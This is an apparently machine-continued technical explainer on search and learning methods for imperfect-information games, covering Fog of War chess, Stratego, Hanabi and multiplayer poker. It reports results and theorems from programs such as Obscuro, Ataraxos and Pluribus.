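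| Chance events | Outcomes per action | List them all if there are few, otherwise merge similar ones and drop the rarest |
| Safe play | Whether all moves are public | Random iterations or DeepStack's lists if they are, otherwise re-solving from an earlier state |
| Value targets | Length and luck | Search values when luck is large, game results when there is none, or a mixture |

These suggestions are based on a few programs, and nobody has tested most of the choices separately. The advice on value targets is the least certain, because Student of Games trained on search values even in chess, which also has no luck.

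Before any training, a developer can estimate the size of one turn by multiplying the number of action pairs, the number of outcomes of each pair, and the number of worlds. If the result exceeds what the network can evaluate in the time available, the developer has to shorten the lists of actions or build a faster simulator. A small version of the game is also worth building to measure exploitability exactly, as Student of Games did with a Scotland Yard map for two detectives and five rounds.

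## Where the guarantees stop: too many private states, more than two players

ReBeL's theorems cover every two-player zero-sum game, but the method is practical only when each public state allows relatively few private states, because its value network needs an entry for each private state. That is manageable for poker's 1,326 hands. In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, and opponents learn a piece's type only when it fights. Sokota and colleagues put the number of possible arrangements above 10³³. Storing one probability for each, at four bytes per number, would take about four billion yottabytes.

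Brown and colleagues cited Recon Chess, in which players see the opponent's pieces only by scouting part of the board, as a game ReBeL cannot handle. Researchers have measured the problem more precisely in Fog of War chess, a related variant in which players see only the squares their own pieces can move to.

### Common knowledge

A fact is *common knowledge* if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. A public belief state has to cover every position consistent with common knowledge, which can be far more positions than either player considers possible.

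Suppose chance picks a number n from 1 to 100 before a round of Matching Pennies. Player 1 learns n/2 and player 2 learns (n + 1)/2, both rounded down. If n is 6, both players learn 3, which tells player 1 that n is 6 or 7 and player 2 that n is 5 or 6. Player 1 has to allow for 7, in which case player 2 would think n is 7 or 8. Player 2 would then have to allow for 8, in which case player 1 would think n is 8 or 9. The chain runs through all hundred numbers, so nothing about n beyond its range is common knowledge, although each player has narrowed it down to two numbers.

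*General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* gives the corresponding counts for poker and Fog of War chess:

| | Positions one player considers possible | Positions that common knowledge leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| HUNL before the shared cards | 1,225 | 1.6 million |
| Fog of War chess | Often a million, sometimes a billion | Can reach 10¹⁸ |

Two chess positions that look quite different can belong to the same public belief state, linked by a chain of nine steps of "I think that you think". A program would have to trace such chains just to list the positions in that state.

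### Knowledge-limited subgame solving

In *Subgame solving without common knowledge*, Zhang and Sandholm (2021) stop the chain early by searching only the positions the program itself considers possible. In the number game, if the program is player 1 and learned 3, it solves for 6 and 7. Player 2 might also consider 5 or 8 possible, so the search includes fixed values for what player 2 would win at those numbers against the program's existing strategy. It ignores the other 96 numbers.

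The saving means losing the safety guarantee. In a second game, player 1 sees a random number from 1 to 100 and player 2 sees nothing. They then play Matching Pennies, and player 2 wins if the coins match. Player 1's blueprint chooses heads 52% of the time whatever the number is, so player 2 can win 0.04 per game on average by always choosing heads.

Now player 1 searches after seeing a 7, for example, and treats the strategy for the other 99 numbers as fixed. Always choosing tails with a 7 lowers the overall rate of heads only to 51.5%, which is still too high, so the search selects tails every time. The same happens for every other number, because each search corrects for the whole error separately. Player 1 therefore always plays tails, and an opponent who does the same wins every game.

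Zhang and Sandholm prove three ways of limiting the damage:

- **Update the blueprint.** The program writes each solution permanently into its blueprint, and plays the old blueprint in the current game. Later searches then see the correction, and exploitability never rises.
- **Search only sometimes.** Two of the program's infostates conflict if the opponent might be unable to tell them apart. In the example all hundred conflict, so the program can safely search in one game out of a hundred.
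- **Accept a weaker guarantee.** If the blueprint is an exact equilibrium, an opponent can exploit the searched strategy only by leaving equilibrium play, which exposes the opponent in turn.

The first two give up most of the benefit of searching during play, and the third requires a blueprint that hardly needs improving. In practice, programs search everywhere and rely on tests. Zhang and Sandholm weakened a blueprint for each of several games by making it play partly at random, then searched at every infostate. Payoffs in these games range from −1 to 1.

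| Game | Exploitability of the blueprint | After searching |
|---|---|---|
| Goofspiel, four cards in random order | 0.171 | 0.077 |
| Liar's Dice, one 5-sided die each | 0.181 | 0.125 |
| Dark Hex on a 2 × 2 board | 0.0683 | 0.0625 |
| Leduc poker | 0.0207 | 0.0191 |
| Kuhn poker | 0.0124 | 0.0015 |
| The hundred-number game | 0.0013 | 0.0098 |

Exploitability fell in every game except the one built to show the weakness, where it rose more than sevenfold. When the blueprint was an exact equilibrium, it stayed unexploitable after search in every game. These games are tiny, however, and in Leduc poker and Dark Hex the gain was under 10%. For poker, Zhang and Sandholm expect no improvement over belief-based search, since listing the common-knowledge positions already takes little compute.

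Their Fog of War chess program had no blueprint. It evaluated positions with Stockfish, an engine for ordinary chess, and lost 9–1 to the top-rated human player.

### Obscuro

The 2025 successor, Obscuro, also optimises the program's own strategy in the neighbouring positions. In the number game, a player 1 who learned 3 would also reconsider how to play with 5 and 8, because player 2 might suspect either. The search still leaves out everything further along the chain, so the theoretical gap remains.

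Obscuro keeps a list of every position consistent with what it has seen, usually up to a million. On each move it draws at most a few hundred of them at random, adds what it calculated on the previous move, and runs Predictive CFR+ while the tree grows. Stockfish evaluates the leaves as if both players could see the whole board. This gives each position a single value, the approach that failed in Rock-Paper-Scissors. It works well enough for Obscuro because the search is deep enough to include much of the bluffing, and because most positions depend mainly on who has more pieces.

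| Opponent | Games | Obscuro's score |
|---|---|---|
| The 2021 program | 1,000 | 85.1% |
| People rated 1450 to 2006 | 100 | 97% |
| The top-ranked human player | 20 | 80% |
| Obscuro without the neighbouring strategies | 1,000 | 58.0% |
| Obscuro without limits on randomising | 1,000 | 70.2% |
| Obscuro with a simple hand-written evaluation | 1,000 | 81.9% |

Obscuro's 16–4 result against the top player, achieved on consumer hardware, is strong evidence of superhuman play. In ablations, replacing Stockfish's evaluation with a count of pieces and visible squares weakened Obscuro far more than removing any part of the search did, although even that version scored 55% against the 2021 program. A similar program for a game without a strong open-information engine would need a learned evaluation.

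Obscuro also chooses among at most three moves, and randomises only when it calculates that this is safe. The 70.2% shows that this approach wins games against a copy of Obscuro, but not that it makes the strategy less exploitable.

### Search as one more learning step

Another approach, from *The Update-Equivalence Framework for Decision-Time Planning* (Sokota, Farina and colleagues, 2023), doesn't solve subgames. It starts from learning rules whose latest strategy improves with each update, unlike CFR, where only the average strategy converges. If such a rule improves the strategy when applied everywhere in the game, a program can wait until it reaches a decision and apply the next update only there. The program doesn't need values for the other infostates in the public state, so the amount of hidden information no longer determines how much computation it needs.

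The search has three steps:

1. Draw hidden situations that fit what the player has seen, assuming everyone has followed the current strategy.
2. For each legal action, play the game out from those situations with the current strategy, and average the results.
3. Shift the strategy at this decision towards the better actions, by a limited amount.

For cooperative games, the rule in step 3 is *mirror descent*, which multiplies each action's probability by e^(ηq), where q is the action's average result and η the step size, and rescales. For adversarial games, *magnetic mirror descent* adds a pull towards a fixed reference strategy ρ, called the magnet:

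$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a)\;\propto\;\big[\pi(a)\,e^{\eta q(a)}\,\rho(a)^{\eta\alpha}\big]^{1/(1+\alpha\eta)}$$

Here α is the strength of the pull. Suppose a player currently folds 80% of the time and calls 20%, and the simulations give folding a value of 0 and calling a value of 1. A search that took the best action would always call. With η = 1, mirror descent calls 40% of the time. Adding a uniform magnet with α = 1 raises this to 45%, because the magnet pulls towards an even split. Small steps matter because the values were estimated under the old strategy and apply less the further the player moves from it. In an adversarial game, a large step also causes the kind of cycling seen in CFR's latest strategies.

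Sokota and colleagues proved that a small enough step never makes a fully cooperative team worse. They tested this in Hanabi, where two partners see each other's cards but not their own and score up to 25 points together. Public-belief search had been the strongest method for this game. Their network learned to guess a player's own cards from past play. The table compares the results with those of the best public-belief search, in which both partners also search.

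| | Five cards each | Time per move | Seven cards each | Time per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy before search | 24.24 | | 23.66 | |
| Public-belief search | 24.62 ± 0.03 | 180 s | 24.18 ± 0.03 | 310 s |
| One learning step | 24.62 ± 0.02 | 2 s | 24.28 ± 0.02 | 2 s |

The methods tie with five cards. With seven cards, there are too many possible deals to list, and the learning step does better by nearly three standard errors. Searches by only one partner, which need less computation, also took about a second but scored 24.52 and 24.17.

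The evidence for adversarial games is weaker. No theorem guarantees that the magnetic version always improves an adversarial strategy. The repeated update did converge in small games, which Sokota and colleagues take as a sign that the search is probably safe. They tested it in Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe and a 3 × 3 version of Dark Hex, two games with almost no public information, in which players place pieces without seeing the opponent's. Starting from uniformly random play and using only ten sampled situations per decision, the search cut approximate exploitability, on a scale from 0 to 100, from 78 to 50 in Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe and from 74 to 50 in Dark Hex. Ordinary training with the same update rule reached 15 and 20 without any search, so the search needs a good strategy to start from.

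### Ataraxos

Ataraxos, Sokota and colleagues' Stratego program, gets that strategy from self-play. One network arranges the pieces, another chooses moves and predicts results, and a belief network learns to predict the opponent's hidden pieces one at a time. The belief network only has to sample likely arrangements, so it doesn't need to store 10³³ probabilities.

Training starts with large steps and a strong pull towards random play, and both shrink over time. Weakening the pull too fast gave quick gains, but the program then randomised too little, stopped improving and often became easy to exploit. During a game, Ataraxos draws arrangements from the belief network, plays up to 40 moves ahead, values the resulting positions with the move network, and takes one magnetic step. This step can be larger than in training because it changes only the current decision and uses better estimates.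 With 1,000 simulated continuations, a move took about 1.26 seconds.

In 2025 Ataraxos played Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player, and won 15 games, lost 1 and drew 4. The games were spread over three weeks, which gave Niemeijer time to look for a weakness, and he knew that the program would not adapt. At that year's world championship, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 games against attendees. The same techniques beat three top-ranked players at Barrage Stratego, a variant with eight pieces each, and set new records in Hanabi and in dou dizhu, a Chinese card game for three.

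Training used 16 H100 graphics processors for a week, plus four more for four days to train the belief network, and cost a few thousand dollars in total. An earlier Stratego program from industry, which didn't reach the level of the best humans, cost about 500 times as much to train.

Ataraxos beat one excellent player over 20 games, but it could still have a hidden weakness. Its belief network and its unsafe search both assume that the opponent plays as Ataraxos does in self-play, and the limited step is the only protection if the opponent plays differently. Ataraxos lacks ReBeL's convergence theorem, whose conditions practical programs don't quite meet anyway, but it can play a game that ReBeL cannot represent.

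### More than one step

A single step also limits how much a search can gain. Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm (2026), in *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games*, keep training a temporary copy of the network during play, starting from the current position. In one version, the opponent plays a resolving game, and a small extra network learns when the opponent should terminate. A simpler version, which is unsafe in general, assumes its beliefs are correct but keeps the magnet fixed at the original strategy.

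The fixed magnet gives a guarantee that CFR lacks. If the original strategy has exploitability ε and the payoffs are at most R, retraining the whole game leaves exploitability at most

$$\varepsilon+R\sqrt{\frac{4\varepsilon}{\eta}}$$

where η is now the strength of the pull, not a step size. A near-perfect strategy therefore stays close to where it was, however long the training runs. The bound is loose for anything less. With ε = 0.01, R = 1 and η = 0.2 it allows 0.46. It also applies to the whole game at once, so a program that retrains separately in each subgame can exceed it.

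In three small games, every method improved poor strategies, and the resolving version improved them most. It slightly worsened the best strategies in Goofspiel and Leduc poker, which Kubicek and colleagues attribute to noise and unfinished training. In larger games, all their methods beat the one-step search, which gained very little in Battleship. Knowledge-limited versions seemed to get worse with more time, and the theoretically unsafe version often beat the resolving one. These last results come from matches against the original strategy, so they measure winnings, not safety.

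### Training without search or CFR

Ataraxos learns by *policy gradient*, which means playing games and directly raising the probability of actions that turned out better than average. For years, researchers expected this to fail in games with hidden information unless they built it around fictitious play, CFR or similar theory. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* that ordinary policy-gradient methods, when properly tuned, are at least as good as methods built on that theory.

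They wrote fast code to compute exact exploitability in five games with between 6 and 27 million infostates: Liar's Dice with two 5-sided dice per player, and Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe and 3 × 3 Dark Hex under two rule sets each. They compared seven algorithms. Three were general policy-gradient methods (PPO, PPG and magnetic mirror descent). The others were RNaD, a method based on fictitious play, one based on CFR, and PSRO, which repeatedly adds best responses to a growing pool of strategies.

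Each algorithm got 50 settings per game and three runs per setting, for a total of 5,250 runs. The five best settings for each algorithm and game then got ten new runs each, another 1,750, so that a lucky run in the first round would not decide the result. All runs lasted 10 million steps, and the whole study used 345,000 processor hours.

The three general methods had the lowest exploitability, at about the same level. RNaD and the fictitious-play method matched them in a few cases but usually did worse. ESCHER, the CFR-based method, did much worse in every game. In direct matches of Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, magnetic mirror descent won 0.30 points per game on average against ESCHER, where a win is worth 1.

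This is good evidence that researchers had underrated ordinary policy gradients. It is much weaker evidence against CFR. Rudolph and colleagues tested only one CFR-based method, and they point out that four of their five games are alike, that they may have missed good settings, and that longer training might change the ranking. They also used Discounted CFR on the full games to get a reference strategy close to equilibrium. The results are no evidence against search, because none of the seven algorithms searches during play.

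ReBeL was not in the comparison either, although it would suit the Liar's Dice version, where each player has only 25 possible rolls and the belief input would be 50 numbers. In the other four games almost every move is hidden, and ReBeL would need a great deal of computation. The study therefore mostly covers games where belief-based search is weakest.

Kubicek and colleagues tested more directly whether search is needed. They gave both sides the same extra computing time at every decision. One side used it to search, and the other used it to continue training its strategy from the start of the game. In Battleship, the searching side won more than 80% of the games.

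Policy-gradient training is still improving, however. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, from May 2026, identifies a source of noise in how these methods judge an action. The standard estimate, GAE, adds up how much better or worse each later step went than expected. In Matching Pennies, suppose player 1 secretly chooses heads and player 2 chooses each side half the time. Heads is as good as tails, so its true advantage is zero, but the estimate is +1 or −1 depending on player 2's choice. This noise remains even with a perfect value network, and it never fades because equilibrium players keep randomising.

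The remedy is a network that estimates the value of every action, so the program can average over the choices a player might have made. In the example, the estimate becomes exactly zero every time. The search-free HUNL program that narrowly beat Slumbot uses the resulting method, VRPO. VRPO had over 15% lower exploitability than tuned policy-gradient methods in three of the five games above, with about 5% more computation. In dou dizhu it overtook PerfectDou, the strongest earlier program it faced, after 40% as many training steps.

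### Three players

The second limit concerns what equilibrium is worth. In this three-player game, adapted from Li and Huang, player 3 has no choices and the payoffs always sum to zero:

| Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets | Player 3 gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | Stay | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep | Leave | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Switch | Stay | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Switch | Leave | −1 | 0 | +1 |

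Keep and Stay form a Nash equilibrium, since neither player gains by changing alone. But if player 1 switches, player 1's payoff stays the same and player 2 loses a point to player 3. Because one player can move points between the other two, an equilibrium strategy doesn't protect player 2 here as it would in a two-player game.

The proofs behind safe search no longer hold, for the same reason. They bound how much an opponent can gain, which with two players also bounds how much the program can lose. With three players, a search can leave player 1's result unchanged and still make the whole set of strategies less stable.

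### How Pluribus searched

Pluribus, the six-player poker program, still used search. It estimated the probability of each hand each player might hold as if everyone had followed Pluribus's strategy, then solved a depth-limited subgame from those beliefs. Li and Huang note that this method, which is unsafe search with more players, had no guarantee.

Six players' hands can be dealt in about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ ways, similar to the number of positions in the common-knowledge sets of Fog of War chess. Pluribus was practical because players' hands are almost independent of one another, a property special to poker. A program can therefore calculate with one list of 1,326 hands per player and never list the combinations.

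### A safety check for each search

In November 2026, Li and Huang proved a bound on how much harm one player's search can do when any number of players take part. They measure a set of strategies by its *best-response gap*, the most that any one player could gain by changing strategy alone. If a player replaces the blueprint σ⁰ with σ¹ inside one subgame, then

$$\text{Gap}(\sigma^1)\le\text{Gap}(\sigma^0)+A+\Theta+\sum_q M_q+\varepsilon$$

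The four added terms are different ways for the gap to grow:

- **A** is how much the searching player could still have gained in the subgame by playing better against the blueprint.
- **ε** is how much of that gain the search failed to collect.
- **M_q** is how much opponent q can win in the subgame beyond what the blueprint promised.
- **Θ** limits how much the players' total winnings can change. It is zero in ordinary poker and positive if the house takes a share of each pot.

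In the three-player example, the blueprint is Keep and Stay and the search returns Switch. Player 2 could now gain a point by leaving, so the gap rises from 0 to 1. Checking only player 2 misses this, because player 2 still gets the promised 0 by leaving. But player 3 was promised 0 and now gets 1, so the M terms sum to 1, which equals the rise in the gap. A check therefore has to cover every opponent, including those who benefit.

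The A term is harder to interpret. Suppose an opponent can leave a two-player game and win 1, or enter a subgame where the searching player chooses between winning 0 and winning 1. In the blueprint, the opponent enters and the searching player takes 0. Each could gain 1 by changing, so the gap is 1. After the search, the searching player takes 1, and the opponent could now gain 2 by leaving, so the gap doubles. But the searching player's strategy is no easier to exploit than before, because the opponent could already win 1 by leaving. The gap can therefore grow even when the search does no harm and only takes advantage of an opponent's mistake.

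The usual resolving game doesn't work with several opponents either. It deals the starting situations with one set of probabilities, but each opponent needs a different set that accounts for everyone else's choices. Li and Huang therefore run the check after the search. Their program computes each opponent's best response inside the subgame and keeps the blueprint if the bound on how much the gap can rise exceeds a tolerance.

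They tested this on three-player Kuhn and Leduc poker with blueprints of varying quality, running 56 searches per method in Kuhn and 540 in Leduc. They counted a search as harmful if it raised the gap by more than 0.02 antes, and used the same tolerance for the check.

| Search method | Harmful, Kuhn | Accepted, Kuhn | Harmful, Leduc | Accepted, Leduc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to the blueprint | 80% | 5% | 12% | 80% |
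| Standard resolving game | 29% | 41% | 2% | 86% |
| Resolving with beliefs like Pluribus's | 20% | 43% | 2% | 87% |

The check accepted no harmful searches, but it also rejected some harmless ones. With the standard resolving game in Kuhn poker, 71% of searches were harmless, but the check accepted only 41% of all searches, so it rejected more than two in five of the harmless ones. In Leduc, it rejected about one in eight harmless searches. With a tolerance of zero, it accepted none of the Kuhn searches and about half of the Leduc searches.

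The check is much faster than the search, taking 27 seconds against 170 minutes in six-player Kuhn poker. But Li and Huang's proof assumes that the subgame runs to the end of the game and that only one player's strategy changes. Pluribus stops its search before the end of the game and uses a short list of continuation strategies to estimate the value of the positions where it stops. An opponent's best response might not be on that list, in which case the check would underestimate M. Li and Huang call the depth-limited case the main open problem.
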